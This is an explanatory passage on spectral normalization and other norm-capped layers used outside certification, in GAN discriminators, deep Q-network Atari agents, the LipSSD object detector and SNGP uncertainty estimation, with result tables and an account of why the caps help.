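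Among newer layers, orthogonal ones have no consistent advantage when the loss and data are the same. In Prach's test with a shared loss, orthogonal SOC reached 62.3% on CIFAR-10 at 36/255, capped CPL reached 62.2% and AOL reached 60.6%. On CIFAR-100, all three were within 0.8 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, the order from CIFAR-10 was reversed, with AOL at 20.8%, CPL at 19.0% and SOC at 17.2%.

Even that reversal may be due more to tuning than to the layers. Prach chose each layer's learning rate on CIFAR-10 and reused it on Tiny-ImageNet. In the earlier 24-hour comparison, which tuned the learning rate separately for each dataset, SOC and AOL scored almost the same on Tiny-ImageNet.

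## What are capped layers good for when no certificate is needed?

A loose product bound shrinks the certified radius, but this doesn't matter if nobody computes one. Many users of capped layers only want stable training or a smoother network. They often normalize only some layers, or divide the weights by a norm too small to give a valid bound.

### Image generators

The generator in a GAN learns from the gradient of the discriminator (the critic of earlier examples) at the generated images. An unrestricted discriminator can give all real images one score and all generated images another, with an abrupt jump between them, which leaves no gradient at the generated images. Limiting the discriminator's slope forces the scores to change gradually between the two groups, so the generator has a gradient to learn from.

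Miyato and colleagues normalized every layer of the discriminator, using the flattened norm for convolutions, and used batch normalization in the generator. The table gives their 2018 results. The inception score uses a pretrained classifier to measure how recognizable and varied the generated images are, so higher is better. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures the difference between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. The orthogonality penalty is the one from Parseval regularization. The last two rows are for networks with skip connections.

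| Method for the discriminator | CIFAR-10 inception score | CIFAR-10 FID | STL-10 inception score | STL-10 FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping | 6.41 | 42.6 | 7.57 | 64.2 |
| Gradient penalty (WGAN-GP) | 6.68 | 40.2 | 8.42 | 55.1 |
| Weight normalization | 6.84 | 34.7 | 7.16 | 73.4 |
| Orthogonality penalty | 7.40 | 29.0 | 8.56 | 46.7 |
| Spectral normalization | 7.42 | 29.3 | 8.28 | 53.1 |
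| Orthogonality penalty, residual | 7.92 | 23.8 | 8.72 | 42.4 |
| Spectral normalization, residual | 8.22 | 21.7 | 9.10 | 40.1 |

Spectral normalization clearly beat the first three methods on CIFAR-10. It also worked at high learning rates where the gradient penalty failed to train good generators. In the plain network, the orthogonality penalty matched spectral normalization on CIFAR-10 and beat it on STL-10, but in the residual network it did worse on both datasets.

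On ImageNet, GANs without normalization collapsed at the start of training. Those with the orthogonality penalty stopped improving after about 20,000 updates, while those with spectral normalization kept improving. Miyato and colleagues think the penalty forces the discriminator to use directions it should ignore. As evidence, they report that widening its final layers on STL-10 made the images worse with the penalty but not with spectral normalization. Small singular values, which can reduce a classifier's certified radius, may therefore be useful in a discriminator.

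These discriminators can have a Lipschitz constant above 1. Besides the error from flattened kernels, *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) identifies skip connections and pooling as causes. For example, summing each channel over s positions has a norm of √s, or 8 for an 8 × 8 grid.

Spectral normalization is still used, often with other methods. *Generating Heterogeneous 3D Geological Microstructures from 2D Images* (2026) applies it to every convolution in the discriminator and also penalizes the discriminator's gradient at real images.

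### Why does it stabilize them?

*Why Spectral Normalization Stabilizes GANs* attributes much of the benefit to the size of the gradients that update the weights. In a network without biases, the gradient for layer i is the product of the signal entering the layer and the gradient arriving from above. The layers below limit the first and the layers above limit the second. With ReLU activations and no sigmoid at the output, this gives

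‖∇D(x) for layer i‖ ≤ ‖x‖ · (product of the norms of all the other layers).

If every norm is at most 1, no layer's gradient can be longer than the input x. If ten layers each have a norm of 3, the limit is 19,683 times as large. (These gradients are with respect to the normalized weights.)

Limiting the slope of the whole discriminator doesn't guarantee that each layer's gradient stays bounded. If two layers have norms of 100 and 0.01, the product of the norms is 1, but the gradient for the second layer can be 100 times as long as the input. On MNIST, some layers of an unnormalized discriminator had extremely large gradients throughout training, while the gradients of the normalized one stayed within the bound.

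Gradients can also vanish, either because the weights are too small or because they are so large that the scores reach a flat part of the loss. LeCun initialization, a classic remedy, gives the random weights in a layer with n inputs a variance of 1/n, which keeps the signal about the same size from layer to layer. The paper proves that spectral normalization limits the variance of random weights in an m × n matrix to 1/max(m, n). For Gaussian weights, it also proves a lower bound that is smaller by a constant and a logarithmic factor. In experiments on CIFAR-10, the upper limit continued to hold during training. Without normalization, the variance grew, the gradients shrank and the images got worse.

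The theorem is compatible with the finding that gradients shrink as they pass through capped layers. Spectral normalization gives the entries of a large n × n random matrix a variance of about 1/(4n), a quarter of the variance under LeCun initialization, so a typical gradient still halves at each layer. The theorem shows only that this loss doesn't get much worse as layers become wider.

The paper compares its method with unnormalized networks, whose gradients can explode or vanish during training. Orthogonal layers would avoid shrinking the gradient, but the paper leaves them to future work. Some shrinkage is also acceptable in discriminators because they are fairly shallow. Seven random 3×3 convolutions capped by their flattened norms keep about 13% of the gradient's length, before counting the activations.

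The size of the cap can matter a great deal here. Dividing the weights of each convolution by its true norm made gradients vanish on CIFAR-10, and the images were poor. Multiplying the normalized weights by 1.75 restored the gradients and the inception score to about the level reached with flattened norms. Over seven layers, that multiplier raises the product bound from 1 to about 50.

The paper also proposes dividing by the average norm of two flattenings and then multiplying by a tuned constant. This improved the FID from 31.4 to 26.9 on CIFAR-10, where the best constant was 1, and from 75.1 to 69.0 on ImageNet. Without the constant, gradients vanished on ImageNet and the FID was 265.

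The explanation also appears in applied work such as *Physics-informed, Generative Adversarial Design of Funicular Shells* (2026), which repeats it for a GAN that designs thin curved structures. But the original paper says that gradient control is probably not the only reason the method works.

### Game-playing agents

Training is also unstable in deep reinforcement learning, where a network learns from the results of its own actions. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates how much future reward each action will bring. Its training targets depend partly on its own earlier estimates, and its data change as it learns.

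Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues (2021), in *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, capped the norm of only the second-to-last layer at 1 and tested this on 54 Atari games without retuning any other settings. The scores in the table are scaled so that 0 is random play and 100 is human performance. C51 is a version of DQN that predicts a distribution of rewards, and Rainbow adds several further improvements to C51.

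| Agent | Mean, no cap | Mean, one capped layer | Median, no cap | Median, one capped layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN with RMSprop | 357 | 375 | 103 | 105 |
| DQN with Adam | 358 | 720 | 119 | 178 |
| C51 | 779 | 1,073 | 182 | 248 |
| Rainbow, published result | 855 | – | 227 | – |

Median scores for DQN with Adam and for C51 also rose by more than a third, and a few games with very high scores affect the median less than the mean. Capping a layer lowered the score in only 3 of the 54 games for DQN and 11 for C51.

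Capping every layer's norm at 1 made the agents worse. Gogianu and colleagues point out that the correct estimates needn't be smooth. In Pong, for example, an action that makes no difference while the ball is far from the paddle can lose the point once the ball is close. In a small experiment with a three-layer network, raising the cap on all the layers restored good performance.

Smoothness does not seem to explain the gains well. Gogianu and colleagues trained 2,400 agents on four simplified Atari games and recorded the steepest slope of each network over 100,000 game steps. Steeper networks tended to score lower, but the rank correlation was only between −0.13 and −0.20 in three games and −0.45 in the fourth. Some capped networks were steeper than the uncapped ones and still played better. A gradient penalty, which encourages smoothness directly, at best made no difference.

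They then tried to reproduce the benefit without capping anything. They left the network as it was and divided its gradients by ρ, the product of the norms of the layers they would otherwise have normalized. Adam's step for a weight is

η·v / (√s + ε),

where η is the learning rate, v is a running average of the gradient, s is a running average of its square, and ε is a small constant. Dividing the gradient by a slowly changing ρ divides both v and √s by ρ, so the step becomes

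η·v / (√s + ρε).

The only effect is to multiply Adam's ε by ρ. This ε is usually tiny, but here it was 0.0003125, large enough to affect the step size. For a weight with a steady gradient of 0.0003, raising ρ from 1 to 10 cuts the step from 49% of the learning rate to 9%. For a gradient of 0.03, the step falls only from 99% to 91%. So as the norms grow during training, Adam takes smaller steps for weights with small gradients.

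This change to the optimizer recovered the gains from spectral normalization on the simplified games, as did multiplying ε by ρ directly. Both methods also worked when ρ included the norms of all the hidden layers, although capping all those layers made training fail. This is strong evidence that the benefit comes mainly from how the weights are updated. That doesn't fully explain the benefit, though, because RMSprop has a similar constant and gained very little from the cap.

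### Object detection

An object detector has to draw boxes around objects as well as classify them. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) limits the layer norms of SSD, an established detector. Its layers are stricter than capped ones because Björck's algorithm orthogonalizes the kernels to keep the singular values close to 1. It also replaces ReLU with GroupSort. An earlier detector with plain spectral normalization used only two classes and was tested against noise and blur, not deliberate attacks.

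LipSSD guarantees a limit on how quickly the class scores can change, but it does not certify the detections. The part that predicts the boxes has no such limit, and the final step, which discards overlapping boxes, makes certification difficult. One max-pooling layer also has a Lipschitz constant of 3 instead of 1, because its windows overlap and each input value can appear in nine of them.

The table gives mean average precision, a detection score out of 100 in which a box is correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half. SLipSSD is a looser version that multiplies each convolution's output by a factor based on the layer's shape. The attack is designed to make the detector miss objects. Its size is 3 on Pascal VOC (everyday photographs) and 1 on KITTI (street scenes) and LARD (airport runways).

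| Dataset | SSD, clean | SLipSSD, clean | LipSSD, clean | SSD, attacked | SLipSSD, attacked | LipSSD, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 78.7 | 65.1 | 56.6 | 2.2 | 19.5 | 37.4 |
| KITTI | 79.8 | 80.0 | 76.8 | 32.7 | 76.3 | 75.9 |
| LARD | 95.1 | 95.4 | 94.8 | 16.0 | 24.4 | 47.7 |

On KITTI and LARD, the looser version was more robust than the ordinary detector, with no loss in clean performance. On Pascal VOC, which has 20 classes, clean performance fell by 14 points for SLipSSD and 22 for LipSSD. Part of this drop may come from having to train from scratch, since orthogonal layers can't start from the usual pretrained weights. Training also took about twice as long.

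Adversarial training was more effective than the norm limits alone on Pascal VOC. An ordinary SSD trained on attacked images scored 64.1 on clean images and 33.1 under an attack of size 5. SLipSSD without adversarial training had a similar clean score, 65.1, but scored only 7.3 under that attack. SLipSSD with adversarial training scored 61.2 and 34.7. Compared with adversarial training alone, the combination was clearly better against an attack that changes the labels (53.7 compared with 38.4) but slightly worse against the attacks used in training. Limiting the norms therefore looks more useful as an addition to adversarial training than as a replacement for it.

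### Recognizing unfamiliar inputs

Classifiers can be very confident about inputs unlike anything in their training data. One cause is feature collapse, in which a network maps an unfamiliar input to almost the same internal representation as a familiar one. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with SNGP, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process. SNGP applies spectral normalization to the hidden layers and replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain farther from the training data.

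*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, ranks SNGP among the strongest methods that use a single network. According to the survey, SNGP matches an ensemble of several networks at calibration and at detecting unfamiliar inputs, with little more computation than running one network.

In theory, the cap stops distances between inputs from collapsing to zero, though the guarantee is weak. Suppose a residual block computes x + g(x), where the branch g has a Lipschitz constant of at most α < 1. The branch can cancel at most a fraction α of the distance between two inputs, so at least 1 − α of it remains. With α = 0.5, ten blocks are guaranteed to keep only about 0.1% of each distance.

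In practice, SNGP does not keep this guarantee. Liu and colleagues note that a strict cap can push blocks towards the identity and limit what the network can learn. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), which introduced the method, used a cap of 6 for a wide residual network, and the software library *probly* (2026) still uses 6. The cap also applies only to the convolutions, not to batch normalization layers, and *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) found that these layers can have Lipschitz constants of up to about 12 in trained residual networks.

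Even a cap below 1 would not be enough to preserve distances between inputs in most image networks, because these networks reduce the size of their input as they go. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that no network with fewer outputs than inputs can keep a fixed fraction of every distance. They argue that residual blocks can still preserve differences in the coarse content of images, which survives when a network discards pixels.

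Their argument requires each branch to shrink these coarse differences, so they checked how often this happened in small networks trained on pictures of clothing. With caps below 1, it happened for every pair of images they tested. With a cap of 6, it happened for 92% to 100% of pairs, depending on the block, and with no cap, it still happened for 86% to 100%.

The exact value of the cap therefore seems to matter little for SNGP, and the 2020 paper also reports that performance was not sensitive to it. It is less clear whether SNGP needs a cap at all. On a two-dimensional toy problem, Liu and colleagues found that a residual network with the new output layer but no cap was still too confident far from the training data. But *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023), which tested larger networks on image datasets, attributes most of the protection against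 feature collapse to the residual connections.
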